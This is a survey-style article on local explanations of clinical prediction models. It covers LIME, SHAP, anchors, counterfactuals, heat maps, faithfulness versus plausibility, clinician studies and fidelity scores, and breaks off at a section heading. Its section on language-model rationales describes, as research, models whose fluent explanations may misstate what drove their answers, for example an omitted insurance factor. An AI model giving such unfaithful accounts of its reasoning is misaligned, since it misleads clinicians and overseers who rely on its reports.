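# Local explanations of clinical prediction models: coverage, faithfulness and unusual patients

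## What is a local explanation of a clinical prediction?

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's recorded data to estimate the chance that a condition is present now (a diagnostic model) or that something will happen later (a prognostic model). Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, give the example of SCORE-2, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease from their age, smoking status, blood pressure and cholesterol. Many newer models, called black boxes, combine their inputs in ways that nobody can follow by reading them. A local explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output for a particular patient.

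An invented patient, a 71-year-old woman, has spent 24 hours in intensive care on a ventilator and on drugs to maintain her blood pressure. Her lowest score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 (no response) to 15 (fully awake), was 9. Her platelet count is low, and her blood urea nitrogen, which rises when the kidneys work poorly, peaked at 41 mg/dL. A model takes in several dozen values like these and returns a 38% risk of death. The average on the unit is 12% and the hospital's alert threshold is 30%, so her prediction triggers an alert. A local explanation is meant to show why the model gave this patient such a high risk.

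*Early prognostication for ICU patients with combined respiratory and circulatory failure* describes a real model for patients who need the same two kinds of support. It was built from a single centre's records with XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees. Across those patients, the most influential inputs were the lowest coma score, age and the lowest platelet count. That ranking is a global explanation, which describes how the model behaves overall. It doesn't show which inputs mattered most to the woman's prediction. Her age may have had almost no effect, and her urea, which isn't in the top three, may have had the largest. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, note that inputs that matter globally may not matter locally, and vice versa. A global explanation can still be used to explain a single patient's prediction, but Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek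 (2021), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, expect it to be less accurate than a local one.

A local explanation describes how the model reached its prediction, which is easy to forget when the inputs are clinical measurements such as platelet counts. Carriero and colleagues simulated 20,000 patients and trained a model to predict kidney disease. An insulin prescription had the strongest link to the predictions and raised them, although insulin had no effect on the kidneys in the simulation. Diabetes caused both the prescriptions and the disease, but it was not one of the model's inputs. The explanation described the model accurately, but it would have been dangerous to treat it as a reason to stop someone's insulin. Similarly, if low platelets appear in the explanation of the woman's 38%, this means that her platelet count raised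 the model's prediction, but it doesn't show whether a transfusion would help her.

Some models are readable by design and need no separate explanation. As Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*, trained a 15-variable score for death in hospital that fits on a card. The woman would get 7 points for her age, 9 for the ventilator and 5 for her urea. If the other twelve variables brought her total to 63, her predicted risk would be 39.4%, and anyone could check the sum.

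A black box needs a post-hoc explanation, which a second procedure produces after the model is trained. The line between black boxes and interpretable models is blurry, and Carriero and colleagues call it a false dichotomy because most readers can't follow a logistic regression with hundreds of inputs either, and clinicians differ in which models they can follow.

### How the explanations are made

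*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) sorts explanations by what the user receives: weights on the inputs, a rule, an altered case, a map over an image or a set of typical examples. Weights are the most familiar, and there are two well-known ways to get them.

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, fits a local surrogate: a simple model that imitates the clinical model near one patient. To explain the woman's 38%, the software makes some thousands of altered copies of her record and runs each through the black box to get its risk. It gives each copy a weight that shrinks with distance from her real record. Then it fits a linear model with only a few inputs to the weighted results, and the coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for

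$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here *x* is the patient, *f* the black box and *g* the linear model. Each *z* is an altered copy of the patient, and *z′* is the same copy in a simplified form that records only whether each component is present or absent. *D* is a distance, and *σ* sets the size of the neighbourhood around the patient. *Ω* penalises complexity, though in practice Ribeiro and colleagues capped the number of inputs. In their medical example, a model labels a patient as having flu; sneezing and headache count towards the label, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The linear model is fitted separately for each patient and only has to match the black box close to that patient.

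An attribution is a local explanation that gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. LIME's weights and SHAP values are both attributions. Lundberg and Lee based SHAP values on Shapley values, a method from game theory for splitting a payout among players who earned it together.

Suppose the woman's model used only her coma score and platelet count. With neither value known, the best guess of her risk is the average, 12%. Adding only the coma score raises it to 24%, adding only the platelet count raises it to 18%, and adding both raises it to 38%. The coma score therefore contributes 12 points if it is added first and 20 if it is added after the platelet count. SHAP averages these to give the coma score 16 points, and the same calculation gives the platelet count 10. Together they make up the 26-point difference between 12% and 38%.

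With more inputs the average runs over every order in which they could arrive:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

*F* is the full set of inputs, *v(S)* is the expected output when only the inputs in *S* are known, and *φᵢ* is the attribution to input *i*. Fifteen inputs have 32,768 possible subsets, so software usually avoids evaluating them all. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's method of perturbing inputs and fitting a simple model also returns Shapley values if a particular formula replaces its distance weights.

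What does it mean for a platelet count to be "unknown"? Most models can't run on part of a record, so the software fills the gaps with values from background data, a set of reference patients, and averages the outputs. Carriero and colleagues drew 5,000 patients at random from the data they had used to develop their model. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other choices in use, among them the population mean and a record of all zeros. (Whether the filled-in values should fit the known ones is a further choice, and it separates marginal from conditional Shapley values.)

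The choice of background changes what the attributions explain, even though the woman's record and her predicted risk of 38% stay the same. If the background is the whole unit, her attributions have to add up to 26 percentage points. If it is only ventilated patients, whose average risk might be 30%, they have to add up to 8, and the ventilator may receive no attribution at all.

If-then rules drop the weights. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) proposed explaining a prediction with an "anchor", a short set of conditions that pins the model's output in place whatever the other inputs do. For the woman it might read: if the lowest coma score is 9 or less and the patient is on a ventilator, the model raises an alert. The precision of a rule *c* is the probability that another record which meets it gets the same output:

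$$\text{precision}(c)=P\bigl(f(z)=f(x)\;\big|\;z\text{ satisfies }c\bigr)$$

The search for an anchor rule adds one condition at a time, choosing the one that most improves precision on sampled records, and stops when precision is high enough. Longer rules tend to be more precise and to apply to fewer people. *MAnchors* (2025) formally defines the goal as finding the rule with the largest coverage (the one that holds for the largest region of inputs) among those that very probably reach a set precision. In a comparison on health records, *A Comparative Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2021) shows an anchor for a predicted death with precision 0.96 and coverage 0.22. This means that roughly a fifth of records fitted the rule, and the model gave the same output for about 96% of them. Coverage here describes a single rule, but the term is also used for the share of patients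 who get any explanation at all.

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of what would have had to be different. The woman's might be: had her lowest coma score been 12, the risk would have been 29% and no alert would have gone up. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, look for the smallest change that moves the output to a chosen target *y′*, by searching for an altered record *x′* that minimises

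$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x'),\qquad d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

and raising *λ* until the output is close enough to the target. MAD is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much an input varies from person to person, so a change counts as small if people often differ by that much. Adding up absolute differences also favours solutions that alter few inputs. Wachter and colleagues tried this on a diabetes model with eight inputs, asking what would bring each woman's risk score to 0.5, and kept every input within the range seen in training. For one woman the answer was a two-hour insulin level of 154.3. For another it took two changes, a glucose concentration of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5. There is usually more than one answer. A search from a different starting point might leave the intensive-care patient's coma score alone and change her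 urea and platelets instead, and both statements would be true of the model.

A heat map explains an image model's output by colouring the regions that counted most towards it, which is easier to read than a list of pixels. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) describes a method of the same name for convolutional networks, image models whose layers turn a picture into stacks of small grids, each responding to some visual pattern. If such a network labels the woman's chest X-ray as pneumonia, Grad-CAM takes the last of these layers and computes, for each cell of each grid, how much the pneumonia score would rise if the cell's value increased slightly. The average over a grid is that grid's weight. The method then adds the weighted grids together and sets negative totals to zero, which leaves only the regions that favour pneumonia. The map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in some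 of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues discuss, and software stretches it over the X-ray. Occlusion, an older approach, covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls. It needs a new run of the model for every patch, so Grad-CAM takes much less computation.

An off-data input is an artificial patient record, made while computing or testing an explanation, that resembles no real patient. Early versions of Wachter and colleagues' search produced similarly unrealistic values for law students, such as a grade average of −1.6 or a value of 0.3 for a race variable that could only be 0 or 1.

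### Which patients are unusual

Real patients can be strange too, and in ways that don't have much to do with each other.

A patient may have a rare condition or outcome, so the training data contain few cases like theirs. Death is one such outcome in intensive care, and Zhu and colleagues treat the patients who died as the minority class in their data. But a patient who dies of something uncommon can still have a chart similar to those of other patients on the ward.

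A patient may also be unusual because they belong to a small group, such as pregnant women or eighteen-year-olds in most intensive care units. The record may show group membership in a single field, or not at all.

A third possibility is a rare combination of ordinary values. In intensive care, a pulse of 62, a temperature of 39.8°C and a systolic blood pressure of 85 are each unremarkable. A patient with all three at once is unusual, because fever and low blood pressure normally raise the pulse, but checking the values one at a time would not reveal this.

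"Atypical patient" is the general term for all of these, meaning a patient unlike most of those in the training data. An out-of-distribution patient comes from a population or setting that the training data do not represent, such as another hospital, or the same hospital ten years later with different drugs and tests. Zhu and colleagues trained their score on one public database, MIMIC-III, and used another, eICU, as out-of-distribution data. Cheng, Ye and Wei (2026), in *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, did much the same for neurological intensive care, developing their model on MIMIC-IV and testing it on eICU. The label depends on where a patient comes from, so many patients given it at a new hospital will look just like patients at the old one.

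People confuse being unusual with being close to the decision threshold. If the alarm is set at 30%, a small change in one blood test could cancel the alert for a patient with a predicted risk of 31%, yet the training data may contain thousands of similar records. An unusual patient can have a predicted risk of 2% or 95%, far from the threshold.

The other is being wrongly predicted. The model in *Early prognostication for ICU patients with combined respiratory and circulatory failure* had a sensitivity of 0.492 at its cut-off, so it missed about half of the patients who died. Many of those patients presumably had ordinary records, similar to those of patients who usually survive. A model can also be right about a very unusual patient, by luck or because the one input that mattered was ordinary. And it isn't always clear what "wrong" means for one person's risk estimate. If the woman with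 the 38% risk goes home, the model has not made a mistake, since 62 of every 100 patients with that risk would be expected to go home.

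## How does a faithful explanation differ from a plausible one?

Suppose the explanation of the woman's 38% lists her coma score, platelet count and urea. An intensive care doctor would find the list plausible, since all three tend to be worse in patients who die. The list could still be unfaithful, because most of the 38% might have come from something else in the record, such as the number of blood tests staff ordered overnight.

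In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output. They complain that many researchers confuse the two or don't state which one they are after. They were writing about models that process language, but *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) applies the same terms to medical images. Both terms describe the explanation, not whether the prediction is correct. If a model labels a healthy lung as pneumonia, a faithful explanation shows what led to the wrong label.

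Faithfulness is hard to define because it is unclear what counts as the reasoning of several hundred small decision trees added together. Jacovi and Goldberg found no standard definition, only assumptions that researchers build into their tests. One common assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.

That assumption can fail when two markers are correlated. Creatinine, another blood marker of kidney function, usually rises along with urea. Suppose one model uses only urea and another uses only creatinine. They give most patients nearly the same risk, and "poor kidney function" is an equally plausible reason for both, but an attribution to urea is faithful only to the first model. The predictions differ only for someone with high urea and normal creatinine, for instance after a bleed in the gut. If researchers had few such patients, the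 two models would look identical, and an explanation method that correctly attributed the first model's predictions to urea and the second's to creatinine would fail the test.

### Four combinations

An explanation can be faithful, plausible, both or neither. The scorecard from Zhu and colleagues is faithful because its points are the model's actual calculation, and plausible because doctors would expect age, ventilator use and urea to count.

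A sepsis alert can come with an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. Suppose a model predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, for a man with a fever. The explanation attributes the prediction to his temperature and white cell count, which are textbook signs of sepsis. But when a developer replaces both with normal values, the predicted risk hardly changes. It drops only when the developer deletes the record of a blood culture, a test that another doctor ordered because he already suspected an infection. The doctor on duty treats the alert as a second opinion, although it mostly repeats the other doctor's suspicion. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a forecast of reoffending and believes the explanation beside it shows what the forecast was actually based on.

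Suppose an image model labels a chest X-ray as pneumonia, and its heat map is brightest over the word "portable" in the corner. Radiographers take portable X-rays at the bedside of patients who are too ill to move, and in the training data those patients had pneumonia more often. The map makes no medical sense, but it is faithful. The hospital can use it to find the fault before using the model on a ward where every X-ray is portable.

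A heat map can also be neither faithful nor plausible. Suppose a skin model correctly flags a melanoma because of its ragged border, but the heat map highlights a patch of healthy skin near the edge of the photograph. The doctor concludes that the model has made a mistake and ignores a correct warning.

The doctor can see only whether an explanation is plausible. The skin map and the X-ray map look the same to her because both highlight something irrelevant. The sepsis explanation and the scorecard also look the same to her because both list sensible inputs.

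### What a doctor's approval measures

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. Surveys of clinicians have this problem. An expert who finds an explanation reasonable has compared it with medical knowledge, but judging its faithfulness requires comparing it with the model.

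*Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* reports a typical survey. Twelve cardiologists read explanations of heartbeat classifications, in which a language model had turned SHAP values into prose. Eleven agreed that the report "increases trust", and eleven found the explanation of a normal beat plausible. The paper presents this as strong validation of its approach, but the cardiologists would presumably have given the same answers if the SHAP values had been wrong but clinically plausible. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* is more careful. Five clinicians rated its SHAP explanations, with mean scores between 3.60 and 4.60 on seven items, and the paper warns against taking these ratings as evidence of clinical benefit.

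*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a tougher design. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the explanation of a recommended insulin dose so that each input was shown with another input's contribution. Experts then checked that no shuffled item happened to match a rare but real clinical situation. The clinicians, who didn't know about the shuffling, chose a dose while viewing the faulty explanation. If people do as well with shuffled explanations as with real ones, the content of the explanation can't be what helps them. Unlike a satisfaction survey, this design tests whether clinicians use what they read, but it doesn't test whether the unshuffled explanation was faithful.

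Researchers often replace the panel of doctors with a drawing. An expert marks the region that ought to matter, and software measures how far the explanation overlaps with it. A common score is the intersection over union,

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|H\cap M|}{|H\cup M|}$$

where *H* is the region that the human marked and *M* is the region that the explanation highlights. If a radiologist outlines 20 cells of a heat map, the map highlights 25, and 15 cells are in both, the union has 30 cells and the score is 0.5. The map that correctly exposed the word "portable" would score zero.

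Human annotations aren't a very reliable standard either. *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) examines data sets in which people highlight the words that justify a label. Agreement between annotators was often low, although usually better than chance. Few projects asked people to highlight everything relevant, so an explanation could score lower for including a relevant word that the annotator had not highlighted.

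Even so, this kind of scoring is popular. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of papers that introduced new explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers with some quantitative evaluation, 68 used plausibility, making it the most common of the review's twelve criteria.

### Is plausibility worth having?

Researchers disagree about whether explanations should aim to be plausible. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a framework for evaluating explanations, lists plausibility as desirable because people accept and interpret an explanation more easily when it matches what they expect. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* argues that plausibility is useful because a doctor can catch a wrong prediction by noticing that the reasons behind it are silly. But *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*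 (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, because the user wants to understand the decision while the system is built to convince them.

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* goes furthest, recommending against evaluating or optimising explanations for plausibility as an end in itself. The main danger it identifies is the "misleading explanation", a plausible account of a wrong prediction. It supports its case partly with a theorem showing that if plausibility is unrelated to whether the model is right, a doctor working with the model can't be more accurate than whichever of the two is more accurate alone.

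The arithmetic is easy to follow if the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Let the model be right with probability *a* and the doctor with probability *h*. The doctor accepts the model's answer with probability *p*ᵣ when it is right and *p*_w when it is wrong, and otherwise goes with her own. Then

$$A_{\text{team}}=a\,p_r+h\,\bigl[a(1-p_r)+(1-a)(1-p_w)\bigr]$$

Suppose the model is right 80% of the time and the doctor 73%. If she accepts 70% of its answers regardless of whether they are right, their combined accuracy is 77.9%, a weighted average of the two and worse than the model alone. If she accepts 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, combined accuracy rises to 86.6%. Making every explanation more convincing raises both acceptance rates together, so combined accuracy reaches at best 80%, the same as the model alone.

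An explanation improves decisions when it looks worse for wrong predictions than for right ones. Faithful explanations might do this, if models tend to go wrong for reasons that a doctor would find strange. But unfaithful explanations can do it too. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is incorrect. Users would learn to distrust answers that came with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighted text had not influenced the answers. Better decisions show that an explanation is useful, but they are no evidence that it is faithful.

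The recommendation to drop plausibility seems right for anyone choosing between explanation methods, because a method can score higher on plausibility by hiding a model's faults. But plausibility is still useful to a doctor once someone has shown that the explanations are reasonably faithful, because noticing one that makes no sense is a good way to catch a bad prediction.

### Can an explanation added afterwards be faithful?

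Cynthia Rudin, who favours models that people can read directly, argues that a separate explanation can't be completely faithful to the model it explains, and so must be wrong somewhere. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, quote her reasoning that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original.

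Rudin's argument holds for complete faithfulness. The full path of the woman's record through several hundred trees would be a completely faithful account of her 38%, but nobody could use it. An explanation can, however, leave things out and still be accurate. "With a lowest coma score of 12, the model's output would have been 29%" describes a tiny fragment of what the model computes, but it is exactly true if running the model again confirms it. Rudin's argument applies more strongly to a surrogate such as LIME's linear model, which approximates the original model's calculation without reproducing it.

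Jacovi and Goldberg agree that such approximations lose information and will go wrong on some inputs. They conclude that researchers should ask how faithful a method is, for which models and in which regions of the input space, rather than whether it is faithful at all. A method could be faithful enough for a typical patient on the ward but not for an eighteen-year-old.

They also warn that a readable design can't be assumed to give faithful explanations until someone tests it. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language models that weights some words more heavily than others. Researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on their faithfulness. A scorecard doesn't have this problem because adding up its points is the whole calculation.

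Another objection is that hospitals can do without explanations of single predictions. Ghassemi and colleagues doubt explanations for individual patients. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, quotes a call for "rigorous internal and external validation" as a more direct way to get what people want from explanations. This means testing the model on new patients, at the same hospital and at others.

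Validation would probably show that the X-ray model had a fault, because its accuracy would fall on a ward where every X-ray was portable, but not what the fault was. Validation also produces averages, and a model's 90% accuracy across a hospital is little guide to its accuracy for a patient whose combination of values occurs twice in the data. An unfaithful explanation gives no reliable information about her either, though it appears to. The objection is strongest where nobody has tested the explanations, and hospitals should validate their models whether or not they also explain them.

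Hatherley and colleagues defend approximate explanations, arguing that an explanation can help without replicating the model's reasoning. They point out that scientists use idealised models that are literally false, and that human experts often give reasons that don't match the process behind their judgement. They also report the case against such explanations without softening it. Babic and colleagues call explanations added to a model afterwards "fool's gold", and one study found that explanation methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

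Their best evidence is Xinru Wang and Ming Yin's finding that explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. That would be hard with an explanation unrelated to the model, so the finding suggests that those explanations were at least partly faithful. It also counts against the critics' claim, as Hatherley and colleagues report it, that any match between explanation and model is due to chance. LIME fits its linear model to the black box's own outputs, and anyone can measure how close the fit is.

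Some of the other supporting arguments are weaker. Hatherley and colleagues suggest that clinicians can justify their decisions using explanations together with information about how a system was built and tested. If the explanation is unfaithful, though, only the information about testing justifies the decision. They also ask why anyone should hold software to a higher standard than a human colleague, whose explanations can also be biased and overconfident. One answer is that people can question a colleague and learn from working with her when to discount what she says. A hospital could also learn when to discount an explanation method, but it would have to test the explanations for faithfulness.

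### What clinicians do with explanations

Hatherley and colleagues' remaining argument is that explanations make clinicians more accurate. They cite a direct test by Julian Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Those who saw heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the black box's output. They were also more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong, as the team arithmetic requires.

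Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, got a less encouraging result from a larger experiment. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and gave them written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including the chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. They assessed two cases without help, then six with a model's predictions. Three of the six used a standard model and three used one the researchers had deliberately biased. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

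Without help from a model, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them. The heat maps therefore reduced the loss by 2.3 points, but this difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Heat maps may still help a little against a biased model, but even the top of that interval is well short of the 11.3 points that the clinicians lost without them.

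One of the biased models predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. According to Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. This is close to the "portable" example, except that the researchers knew what the bias was because they had built it in. In that example the doctor notices that the map makes no sense. These clinicians would have had to see a bright patch over the bones, work out that the model was responding to age, and then discount its prediction, which most evidently didn't do. One possible reason, which *Sensible AI* (2022) takes from the psychology of how people make sense of events, is that people stop looking once they find an account that is good enough. A radiologist may therefore never try to read a heat map accurately if it seems roughly reasonable.

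Several smaller studies found that a model's prediction helped but the explanation added little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without the model, 87.7% with its prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, but the gain from the heat map was not statistically significant.

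Nicolson and colleagues asked ten clinicians, nearly all of them sonographers, to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw an explanation that compared parts of the image with images from the training data. With ten people, that second drop could easily be chance (p = 0.6), and some of the ten did worse with explanations than without. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better to copy its estimates, though they had not trained for this task.

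The same experiment shows that confidence and trust don't always follow accuracy. The explanations raised the clinicians' confidence by a small but statistically significant amount, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.30 to 3.00, but this change was not significant. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that some participants lost trust because the explanations didn't match how they estimated age by eye. If so, they were judging the explanations by their plausibility. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* likewise found no significant change in clinicians' satisfaction, trust or understanding when explanations accompanied a model's output.

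Other experiments do find that explanations win clinicians over. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested 63 surgeons and physicians who had experience of prescribing blood products before surgery. Each made decisions before and after seeing a system's advice in three forms: the result alone, the result with SHAP values, and the result with SHAP values and a clinical interpretation. There were six cases for each form, and the order varied between participants. The researchers measured acceptance, which "weight of advice" puts on a scale:

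$$\text{WoA}=\frac{\text{final decision}-\text{initial decision}}{\text{advice}-\text{initial decision}}$$

A surgeon who plans to order two units of blood, sees advice to order four and settles on three has moved halfway toward the advice, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. Among senior doctors, the average rose from 0.34 with the result alone to 0.57 with SHAP values and 0.73 with the clinical interpretation. Among residents, it rose from 0.51 to 0.59 to 0.73. In the surgical departments, the differences were small and not statistically significant.

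A higher weight of advice is an improvement only if the advice is good. The study shows that a clinical interpretation persuades doctors better than SHAP values do, but weight of advice does not measure whether the interpretation is faithful. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* measured accuracy, but used only cases in which the advice was correct. In those cases, an explanation that makes people follow advice more often will also make them more accurate. An experiment can distinguish persuasion from better judgement only if it includes wrong predictions, as Jabbour and colleagues' did.

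*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026) asked 14 intensive care doctors and nurses in Australia about conflicting explanations of the same prediction. In one scenario, two methods explained a correct warning that a patient would deteriorate. The top factor from one method matched the vital sign that later set off the alarm, and none of the factors from the other did. The clinicians valued plausible explanations but didn't see the conflict as a major concern, as long as the alert was accurate. That is reasonable when the alert turns out to be right, but clinicians at the bedside don't yet know whether it will.

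### Explanations written by language models

Large language models greatly widen the gap between plausible and faithful explanations because they can write a fluent medical rationale for almost any answer. A SHAP value may be misleading, but it comes from a defined calculation on the clinical model's outputs. A language model's rationale is more generated text, and nothing in how it is produced guarantees a link to whatever determined the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg identified this problem in 2020 in systems trained to imitate human explanations, since such training rewards plausibility without ensuring faithfulness.

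In an example from *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), a language model solves 2x + 5 = 15 correctly and gives the steps a teacher would write down. The steps are valid algebra, but that doesn't show that the model used them to get the answer. Similarly, a medical rationale such as "The swollen leg and fast pulse suggest a clot in the lung" may be sound without being the reason for the model's answer.

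An experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 tested how explanations written by a language model affect people who diagnose skin conditions from photographs. The participants were 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. A diagnostic model supplied the prediction, and some participants also saw one of these explanations or example images of similar conditions.

The lay participants followed the written explanations whether the prediction was right or wrong. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that written explanations raised their accuracy by 13.4% when the prediction was correct, more than the other formats did. When the prediction was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with the written explanation and by 14.6% with the prediction alone. Written explanations also often made people more confident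 in wrong answers. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. A vague explanation fits almost any lesion, so a reader has little to check it against.

The physicians resisted wrong explanations much better, but written explanations didn't improve their accuracy more than the prediction alone did. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with written explanations and by 25.8% with the prediction alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations did make their confidence better match whether they were right, which could matter when a doctor is deciding whether to ask for a second opinion. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* also reports that people relied on the AI more when they saw the explanation before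 forming their own view.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with radiologists that compared three formats of written explanation against no language-model support, over 2,020 assessments. It examined diagnostic accuracy, which, like the figures above, does not measure faithfulness. Experiments like this can find the format that helps doctors most, but explanations in that format could still misstate why the model chose its answer.

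To check a rationale, someone has to change the case and run the model again. Suppose a language model recommends a scan for a clot in the lung and cites a patient's swollen leg and fast pulse. A tester deletes the swollen leg, and the recommendation stays the same. She then restores it and changes only the patient's insurance status, and the model no longer recommends the scan. These results suggest that insurance status, which the rationale omitted, affected the recommendation, while the swollen leg made no difference on its own. One rerun wouldn't prove this, because a language model can give different answers to the same question, and the fast pulse might have been enough without the leg. Many reruns with the same result would be strong evidence that the rationale omitted a factor that mattered. A doctor who only read the rationale would have had no reason to suspect the omission, since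 she might well have given the same reasons herself.

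## How is faithfulness measured for a single patient?

Researchers can't check an explanation against a record of how a black-box model reached its prediction, because no such record exists. Instead, they change something, run the model again and score how well the result fits the explanation. There are many ways to calculate this score, and every one of them can give a bad explanation a high score.

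### Comparing a surrogate with the model

LIME explains a prediction by fitting a surrogate, so one obvious test is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the model's. This is its fidelity. The tester makes altered copies of the patient's record, runs each copy through both models and compares the results. A common score is R²:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_z\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2}{\sum_z\bigl(f(z)-\bar f\bigr)^2}$$

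Here *f* is the black box, *g* the surrogate, each *z* an altered copy and *f̄* the black box's average output over the copies. A score of 1 means the surrogate matched the black box on every copy, and 0 means it did no better than predicting that average for every copy. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), on energy systems, computes R² separately for each case that LIME explains. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) also measures fidelity on altered copies of a single record.

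R² can mislead when the model's output hardly changes near the patient. The denominator in R² is then almost zero, so a surrogate that is off by a tenth of a percentage point can get a very low score.

A more serious problem is that R² measures average fit over the copies, while the doctor reads the explanation at one point, the patient's own record. LIME's surrogate for the woman might match the model to within 2 percentage points on average over her altered copies and still return 24% for her actual record, where the model returned 38%. The alert threshold is 30%, so the surrogate's output would be too low to trigger the alert it is used to explain.

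Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) found this kind of miss in their benchmarks. LIME kept to the permitted number of inputs but systematically failed to reproduce the model's output for the case it was explaining. It sometimes fitted the surrounding copies better than their own two methods, which have to match the model exactly at that case. From their measurements, they traced this advantage to the miss, because a surrogate that doesn't have to match the model's output for the patient has more room to fit the copies around her.

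They propose judging an explanation by its relevance error instead. This takes only those copies that the explanation can't tell apart from the patient, because its weights give them the same total, and measures how far the model's outputs for them are from the patient's:

$$R(w)=\mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\tfrac14\bigl(f(z)-f(x)\bigr)^2\;\middle|\;w\cdot z=w\cdot x\right]$$

Koriche and colleagues work with inputs that are either true or false, such as "urea above 30". If an explanation uses five of these inputs, and altered copies of the patient flip each one by the toss of a coin, only one copy in 32 agrees with her on all five. The error among the copies that resemble her can then be up to 32 times the average over all of them. If the copies flip each input only 5% of the time, about 77% agree with her on all five, and the error among those can be at most 1.3 times the average. Good average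 fidelity is therefore fairly strong evidence that an explanation is faithful for her when the copies stay close to her, but weak evidence when they vary widely. These limits hold only for explanations that match the model's prediction for the patient herself, which LIME's often don't. Koriche and colleagues' methods beat LIME on relevance error throughout, though they were designed to minimise it.

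A simpler check is to compare the two outputs for the patient herself. LEAF, a toolkit that *To trust or not to trust an explanation* introduced in 2021, calls this local concordance:

$$\text{concordance}=\max\bigl(0,\;1-|f(x)-g_K(x)|\bigr)$$

where *g*ₖ is the surrogate cut down to the *K* inputs that the user gets to see. The woman's surrogate would score 1 − |0.38 − 0.24| = 0.86, which looks respectable for an explanation on the wrong side of the alert threshold, so the two outputs are worth printing alongside the score.

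### Why SHAP passes

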